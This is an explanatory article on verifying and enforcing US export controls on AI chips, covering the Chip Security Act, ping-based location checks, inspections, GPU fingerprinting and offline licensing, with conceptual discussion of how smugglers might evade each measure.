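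The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate version already included the Chip Security Act. Two days later, Newsroom America described the act as still under consideration. In either case, the two chambers have to agree on one text, which Rehman expected them to do in December. Around the start of that month, a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still listed the act among proposals that several lawmakers wanted to attach to the bill.

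### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The mandates are new. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a report for IAPS, lists timing as a method not yet used to verify exports, but estimates that exporters could introduce it in about a year. It is partly fair to call the technology untested. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it already has commercial uses and that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 succeeded. But a demonstration does not show how well the technology would work across a large fleet whose owners want to cheat.

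The claim that it is "infeasible" is the hardest of the three to defend. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in that account, there is no written record of it, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November is better evidence, because a company would be unlikely to make customers use a tool to prove where their chips are if it thought that was impossible. The committee's text also accepts audits, so the act would still be workable if pings failed.

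China's top cybersecurity regulator raised a different objection in 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give Americans a back door into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied this. IAPS argues that its design would let owners make verifiable claims about their chips' approximate location without allowing invasive monitoring. That is a reasonable description of a signed reply to a ping, but it fits Fleet Intelligence less well because the agent also sends Nvidia readings of how hard the chips are working.

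Rehman, by contrast, worries that the bill is too weak. "Periodic" audits need not be a surprise, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move or replace equipment beforehand. She also thinks a year is too long to wait.

### Why pings need inspectors

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The estimate is for a system meant only to show that chips are not in a restricted country, and it excludes the cost of following up alarms.

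The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared methods of verifying the location of AI chips in a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. CSET judged pings and physical inspections the two best methods. Pings were more cost-effective in its cost-benefit analysis, and CSET concluded that a ping system with a small number of inspections would probably be the most effective approach.

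Avellar and Grunewald reach a similar view. They rate both pings and inspections as highly effective, but inspections are intrusive and take a lot of work, so they would use pings first and send inspectors when something looks wrong. They doubt that BIS can do much more by itself. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in 2027, which they say would not fully close the gap, so they would let accredited private auditors do some of the work.

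A 2026 American indictment shows why visual inspection is not enough. It accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved replacing the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried makers' labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

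An inspector who asked each server to sign a random number on the spot would have exposed the replicas, because a replica with a sticker cannot do so. A ping system that required daily replies from those serial numbers would have exposed them too. Inspectors can also find cases where someone is using a key to answer pings without the chip it belongs to. Neither method helps much while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because the chips are switched off.

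### When a chip stops answering

The owner of a chip that only reports its location can disconnect it from the internet and keep all of its computing power. When Xbox owners disconnected their consoles in the same way, Microsoft could not tell pirates who stayed offline from customers who had no interest in online play.

A chip verifier can treat a missing reply as evidence if it has a register of every chip sold and owners are required to reply. Under a voluntary scheme, a missing reply would be very weak evidence. IAPS recommends a register of all chips sold and says regulators should look into chips that never report or that stop reporting.

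Fleet Intelligence already records much of the information this would take. Its agents check in regularly, and its inventory shows when each machine was "last seen", according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The same notes show that reports can go missing because of ordinary software bugs. Nvidia fixed one bug that stopped an agent's reports when a driver hung and, in another version, one that blocked a whole server's first report if a single GPU was not visible.

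Suppose that in a fleet of 100,000 chips, 1 per cent, or 1,000 chips, miss any given check for innocent reasons such as repairs and network faults. An Nvidia spokesperson said in October 2026 that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent". If smugglers had taken half of one per cent of this fleet and unplugged the chips, another 500 would miss the check, but two thirds of the missing chips would still be missing for innocent reasons. The real proportion of smuggled chips could be higher, since court cases include only the smuggling that was detected.

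Inspectors visit buildings, so the relevant number is how many innocent buildings they would have to visit. Suppose the fleet is spread evenly over 500 sites, with 200 chips at each, and inspectors can make 20 visits a month. The number of innocent buildings visited depends heavily on the rule for sending inspectors.

| Rule for sending an inspector | Innocent sites flagged | Time needed to visit them |
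|---|---|---|
| At least one chip misses one check | 433 | Nearly 22 months |
| At least one chip misses three weekly checks in a row | 91 | About 4½ months |
| At least ten chips miss the same check | Usually none | Usually none |

The second row assumes that a tenth of the innocent silences are lasting faults, such as dead chips, and that the rest are temporary and random. The third assumes that chips fail one at a time. If whole servers of eight chips fail together, about 13 innocent sites would have ten or more silent chips, which is still less than a month's work.

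Even a small inspectorate could therefore catch a shell company that sold off its whole shipment. An owner who sold three or four chips out of 200 would usually stay under the limit of ten. The second rule would flag that owner along with 91 innocent sites, but inspectors would not have to visit them all in person. Avellar and Grunewald describe video walkthroughs in which the auditor decides where the camera goes. An owner with a dead chip can hold it up to the camera, though Avellar and Grunewald warn that somebody could stage or fake the video.

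These results depend on few chips going silent for innocent reasons. If 5 per cent did, the average site would have ten silent chips, and the third rule would flag more than half of all sites. A seller would therefore need to require customers to report repairs and planned shutdowns in advance. It would also need to treat a chip as silent if its replies were always too slow to be useful, because otherwise a smuggler would choose silence or slow replies, whichever the verifier tolerated.

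The verifier also notices a missing report only after the chip may have been moved. With frequent check-ins it might notice within a day, but the smuggler chooses the day, and the inspector may find only an empty rack. The seller can then refuse further orders, and investigators can start with the last known owner, but neither step recovers the computing power. A chip smuggled before installation never sends a first report, so the register would need a deadline for each new chip's first check-in.

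### Data centres with no connection

Some owners keep their data centres off the internet for good security reasons, so a landmark cannot ping those chips. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill allows periodic on-site audits instead of pings. This exception protects honest owners, but it also gives smugglers a reason to claim that their sites are isolated.

The verifier would have to visit isolated sites more often to make up for the missing replies. If 25 of the 500 illustrative sites were isolated and inspectors visited each one every three months, they would use 100 of the 240 visits available in a year. An auditor could also bring a landmark computer on site and have the chips answer it, which would test their keys as well as their serial numbers.

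Avellar and Grunewald suggest another method that doesn't need a network. The exporter would pick specific chips at random and ask the owner to send them back at short notice. An owner who had sold them to a smuggler could not return them. Honest owners would be without those chips for a while, but the number of requests could be small.

An expert in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a scheme in which neighbouring systems keep checking that the others are still there. The checks show that the machines are together but not where they are, so a smuggler could evade them by moving the whole group, as a company would if it shipped its entire data centre to China. The scheme would suit an isolated site only if someone collected the results.

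### When the key is not in the chip

A timed reply gives the distance to the key, and the verifier infers that the chip is there too. Some ways of faking the location are harder than they seem. Relaying the landmark's question to a chip in China, as car thieves relay a key's signal, only lengthens the round trip. Leaving a different genuine chip in Malaysia does not help either if the verifier has a register, because that chip has its own key and the verifier still gets no reply from the smuggled one.

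A smuggler needs the smuggled chip's key to answer its location checks from an approved country. The TEE.fail researchers extracted a comparable key from an Intel server, though not from an Nvidia GPU. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential mode to resist advanced physical attacks, and think someone with specialised laboratory equipment might recover its keys. If each chip has a separate key, the smuggler would have to extract one for every chip moved. Few smugglers would do this while they could avoid consequences by unplugging the chips, so the risk of key extraction grows as verifiers become stricter about chips that do not respond.

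Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks, which a smuggler cannot copy as he might copy a key. In their test, the processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter repeatedly. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they get there, and that order serves as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a number that changes the delays in the race. Each number produces a different fingerprint, so an old answer won't work for a new number. Before the chip is sold, the verifier records its answers to many such numbers.

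Tee and Happel tested fingerprinting on 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better of two runs matched it every time. Because the test was small, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent within their margin of error, which would be 1,500 chips in a fleet of 100,000. They say they have yet to show that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, at different temperatures or over a chip's lifetime.

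Timing is a further difficulty because the verifier has to allow for the time the race takes, which was about 2.9 seconds per run. Tee and Happel warn that an evader who ran the race faster could use the time saved to hide extra distance. Saving only 1 per cent, or 29 ms, could hide 4,350 km at 150 km per millisecond, about the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing. If the verifier instead measured distance with quick signed replies and checked identity separately with fingerprints, a device in Malaysia with a copied key could answer the pings while the real chip supplied its fingerprints from China.

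## AI chips that need a renewed licence to run

Under offline licensing, a chip counts its own use and stops working when it reaches the limit in a licence that a regulator has signed. It starts again only when someone supplies a new licence. The chip can check the licence without a network connection, so an owner can't keep computing indefinitely by disconnecting it.

Researchers at CNAS and at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed the idea in January 2024. Each licence could allow a set amount of time, energy, calculations or data moved to memory, according to O'Gara and colleagues. When that amount is used up, the chip could stop completely or slow down. Slowing down does less harm to an honest owner whose licence arrives late, but it also leaves a smuggler with a chip that still works.

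Intel already sells similar licences through its On Demand scheme, in which customers pay to unlock certain functions of a processor they own. The scheme shows that a company can control hardware with licences after sale, but it is a weak test of security. A customer who doesn't pay still has a working processor, and so has far less reason to attack the lock than someone whose AI chip has stopped.

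### A design that needs only new firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a maker could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) it allows. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

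Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because he wanted only to turn chips on or off, which does not require identifying what a chip is computing. He therefore thought his design would probably be simpler to write than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to distinguish mining from games.

The chip checks for a stored licence when it starts and whenever its allowance runs out. It accepts a licence only if the chip ID matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure, and the signature is valid under the regulator's public key in its firmware. The chip then records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and does not compute.

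The licence check depends on three hardware features. Firmware verification stops the owner from loading altered firmware that has no meter. Rollback protection stops the owner from loading genuine firmware released before the meter was added. It records the oldest version the chip may run, and that minimum can only increase, as with the fuses in the Xbox 360. Secure non-volatile memory keeps the chip's ID and the last licence number when the power is off. An owner who could restore that memory to an earlier state could reuse the same licence indefinitely.

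Petrie inferred from an Nvidia product document that the H100 has all three, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free. He estimated that a rough version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one six months, and that chips could have it within a year. Dedicated hardware would take two to four years.

Chips already sold are a problem because somebody has to install the update and raise the rollback record. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. Those incentives might work on a large company that wants more chips, but they would not work on someone who already has smuggled ones. Rohlf, who compares these controls to copy protection, adds that evaders will choose chips without the control unless every chip that is powerful enough has it.

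### Staying offline no longer helps

A licensed chip stops working when its allowance runs out unless it receives a new licence, so disconnecting it from the network doesn't let the holder keep using it. An honest owner can still run an isolated data centre by collecting the chips' IDs, sending them to the regulator from another computer, and carrying the licences back in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows licences to be delivered on physical media.

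When licences are delivered by hand, the regulator cannot see where they end up. A shell company in Malaysia could ship its chips to China, keep applying for licences in its own name, and forward each file. The licences would work because the chip IDs would be correct. Petrie expects regulators to catch such false applications through random inspections and then stop issuing licences for the missing chips. Offline licensing thus lets the regulator act against smuggling but does not detect it.

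Location checks and time-limited licences work well together. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Illinois congressman Foster (2025) calls them independent and equally necessary. He suggested putting a trusted device in each data centre, perhaps a locked-down iPhone whose position satellites can confirm, to request a signed reply from each GPU. A reply within 10 microseconds would show that the GPU was within about a mile. If the regulator renewed licences only for chips that replied, a smuggler who kept a chip from replying would eventually lose the use of it.

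### What a 30-day or 180-day licence leaves the holder

The length of the licence determines how long a smuggled chip keeps working after the regulator stops renewing licences. Suppose a buyer pays $30,000 for a smuggled chip that would otherwise run for five years, and that its last licence arrived just before renewals stopped. The final row covers the case where he pays $5,000 a chip to have the licence check defeated.

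| What the holder has when renewals stop | Longest further use | Cost per day of use |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-day licence | 30 days | $1,000 |
| One 30-day licence and a spare | 60 days | $500 |
| One 180-day licence | 180 days | $167 |
| One 180-day licence and a spare | 360 days | $83 |
| A chip whose check no longer works | 5 years | $19 |

Without licensing, the chip would cost about $16 a day. If nobody can defeat the licence check, 30-day licences make the chip roughly 61 times as expensive per day, and 180-day licences about 10 times. If someone can defeat the check for $5,000, licences of any length add less than $3 a day. Shorter licences also make defeating the check more valuable, because the buyer otherwise gets so little use from the chip.

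The table covers only the time after renewals stop, and the regulator may not stop them until some time after the chips are smuggled. If inspectors visit every 90 days and the chips leave just after a visit, the smuggler can keep collecting licences for nearly three months. He could then use the chips for up to 120 days in total with 30-day licences and 270 days with 180-day licences, not counting spares.

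Withholding licence renewals could also halt many chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments could use on AI development after the hardware is in place. As with expiring game tokens, if chips renew at expiry and their dates are evenly spread, half would stop within 15 days with 30-day licences, or within 90 days with 180-day licences. Each spare licence a chip held would delay its stop by a full term. A government that expected to need to pause development quickly would have to keep licences short and allow few spares.

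Honest owners have good reasons to want spare licences and longer licence periods. A spare licence covers them if a courier is late or the regulator's computers fail. An isolated data centre would need about 12 deliveries a year with 30-day licences, but only two with 180-day licences.

Restarts make it harder to control how many unused licences an owner holds. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, because saving the balance would require rewritable memory that the owner can't tamper with. An owner whose chip crashes on the second day of a 180-day licence would need a new one immediately. A dishonest owner could report crashes that never happened and stockpile the extra licences.

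To prevent stockpiling of licences, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new ones only after the chip attests to those it has used. This works as long as the owner can't sign false reports. Someone who extracted the chip's device identity key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with a comparable Intel key, could falsely report every licence as used and keep them all.

A chip also needs memory to record which licences it has used. One-time fuses are the safest place, but Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 50 and blew one for each licence, they would last about four years with 30-day licences and almost 25 years with 180-day licences. But a restart also uses up a licence, so a chip that restarted every month would run out of fuses in about four years even with 180-day licences.

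For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes a version closer to challenge and response. Each time the chip starts, it produces a request containing fresh random data, and the regulator signs that request, so nobody can stockpile answers in advance. However, a restarted chip can't be used until its answer arrives, so at an isolated site someone would have to carry the request out and the answer back after every crash.

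Foster proposes a licence with an expiry date instead of a number of cycles. The owner would renew it every six months, and the chip would check the date against a trusted timer each time it starts. A dated licence expires even if the owner saves it for later. But an evader can then attack the clock, as the DenuvOwO team said it had done with Denuvo's 14-day tokens, so the owner must not be able to set the timer. A chip that checked only at start-up could also run past its date until someone restarted it, whereas Petrie's chip keeps checking while it works.

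### The attack moves inside the chip

With offline licensing, the chip enforces the rule itself, so the system is a local check with a regular supply of tokens. An evader has the same targets as someone attacking a console. He can try to find a flaw that lets him run his own firmware, interfere with the comparison between meter and allowance, or disable the part that halts the chip. He can also tamper with the meter's wiring. If the meter recorded only one cycle in ten, a 30-day licence would last 300 days. Petrie suggests using several meters and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree.

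Genuine firmware can also have flaws, and an owner can keep running a flawed signed release on any chip that has not since raised its rollback record, as miners did with the test driver that Nvidia released by mistake. The regulator could refuse to renew a chip's licence until the owner installed the repair. Xbox Live used similar pressure. This would work on owners who still needed licences, but not on those who had already used the flaw to run their chips without them.

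The regulator's private key is the most dangerous target, because anyone who had it could make licences for every chip. HDCP's master key table and the PlayStation 3's signing key had the same weakness. Petrie would reduce the risk by requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two thirds of an approved group. The chipmaker's own signing key needs equal protection, because anyone who had it could make firmware without a meter look genuine.

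### Whether it would hold against a state

Rohlf thinks a licensing system would have to be nearly perfect to be of much use in the long run. He expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and to target the source code and the computers of the engineers who wrote it. If a memory error let an attacker run his own code on one chip, he could exploit it on every chip of that type. Obscuring the code would not prevent this, and a state could also mount physical attacks.

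Petrie concedes that his firmware version is open to physical attacks, and describes it as "not fully secure". He argues that it could still make evasion unreliable or very expensive, because delicate work on one chip is difficult to repeat on thousands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a related case for firmware controls in general. It proposes controls that would be imperfect but should make unauthorised use more difficult and costly as better-protected chips make up more of the total.

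The disagreement is partly about who would be trying to evade the check. O'Gara and colleagues say that frontier AI developers typically train on more than 100,000 advanced chips. If defeating the check took a technician four hours per chip, modifying 100,000 chips would take 400,000 hours, or 200 people working for a year. If the work ruined one chip in 20, the losses at $30,000 each would be $150 million. That would put most smugglers out of business, but a government that wanted the chips badly could afford it. And if Rohlf's memory error existed, defeating the check might take only a few minutes per chip.

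Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the harder case of states that spend billions of dollars to get round a treaty. They want verification and enforcement to make violations far more difficult, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. They think today's chips are probably insecure against such states, and that it could be very hard to make firmware restrictions on them robust. They still think weaker measures are useful in combination, because inspectors and security cameras can confirm that nobody is modifying the chips.

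That is a good answer for a treaty whose members let inspectors into their data centres. It does little about smuggling, because a smuggler won't let cameras monitor his chips. If a state backs the smuggler, the firmware has to resist tampering without that monitoring, and Rohlf's doubts seem justified. Petrie's case is much stronger against a private reseller with a few hundred chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal called the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), which would put a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure. Tampering with the enclosure would destroy the chip. The secure processor could enforce licences and other rules, which an international authority could update later.

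Because the added processor could be much simpler than the AI chip, Scher and Thiergart estimate that this version would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Building the same protection into the AI chips themselves would take perhaps three to five years. Fitting the processor to existing chips requires physical access, so it would miss any chips already hidden. Each government would also have to trust that the others had not built a secret weakness into the processor or enclosure.

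### The kill-switch objection

Nvidia opposes any control that can disable a chip after sale. When Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 about the H20, a chip the United States had recently approved for export to China, it said its GPUs contain no kill switches or spyware, according to 3DTested. It also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that track or disable chips, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors."

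How exposed offline licensing is to hackers depends on the design. Petrie's chips have no remote shutdown command. A hacker who blocked licence deliveries would have no effect until the owner's spare licences ran out, and the owner could meanwhile have a new one delivered by hand. Spares therefore protect honest owners from hackers as well as from outages.

A stolen regulator key would be more serious. A hacker who had it could forge licences and, with access to a chip, give it one with the highest possible number, after which the chip would refuse every genuine licence. Firmware that can halt a chip may also do so by mistake, and a single bad update could affect many owners at once.

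For a foreign buyer, the more obvious danger is that Washington might refuse to renew the licence. Better security would not remove that danger, because the system is designed to allow refusal. The American industry has raised the same worry about milder measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that mandatory tracking could cost too much and still fail. Transformer describes a related argument that foreign governments may abandon American technology if they distrust chips that report on their owners. They would have more reason to distrust a chip whose licence another government could let lapse.

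Supporters reply that licensing could also open markets. Petrie suggests that the United States might let companies sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules now exclude. This would give Nvidia a commercial reason to cooperate, but only if officials trusted the lock enough to relax the rules and buyers accepted it.

Foster suggests dividing the power to issue licences by giving a share of the signing key to each of six countries that control important parts of the chip supply chain. Any four could issue a licence together, and a thief would need four shares to forge one. No single government could cut a buyer off, but any three could by refusing together. This would probably not reassure a buyer in China, because Foster wants the six to be democracies that agree on keeping the technology from China.

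### Foster's licensing bill

Foster has wanted a licensing law since at least 2025. Before the Chip Security Act appeared that May, Reuters reported that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing chips without a proper licence from starting up. The act as introduced required only tracking. Foster said in his talk that the act left time-limited licences "to be studied but not mandated."

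In November 2026 Foster announced a stricter bill for the following year. According to Infobae, it would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, on 12 November, after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged chip smuggling. Foster said the affair had increased support among his colleagues for checking where chips are, but he did not say it had increased support for licences.

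The phrase "before connecting" could mean that a chip has to show a licence only when it joins a network, in which case an owner who stayed offline could ignore the rule. The version in Foster's 2025 talk avoids this by checking the licence at every start, but it would need firmware that the owner could not bypass. Foster said that Nvidia's public documents were inconsistent on whether its GPUs have a debug mode that skips secure boot. He thought that exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode, and that Nvidia could probably remove it in firmware.

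Foster wants the licences to do more than curb smuggling. Owners would have to renew them every six months, so governments could regularly ask what large groups of chips are being used for. He hopes that international meetings on AI safety would then have something definite to negotiate, namely the conditions for getting a licence.
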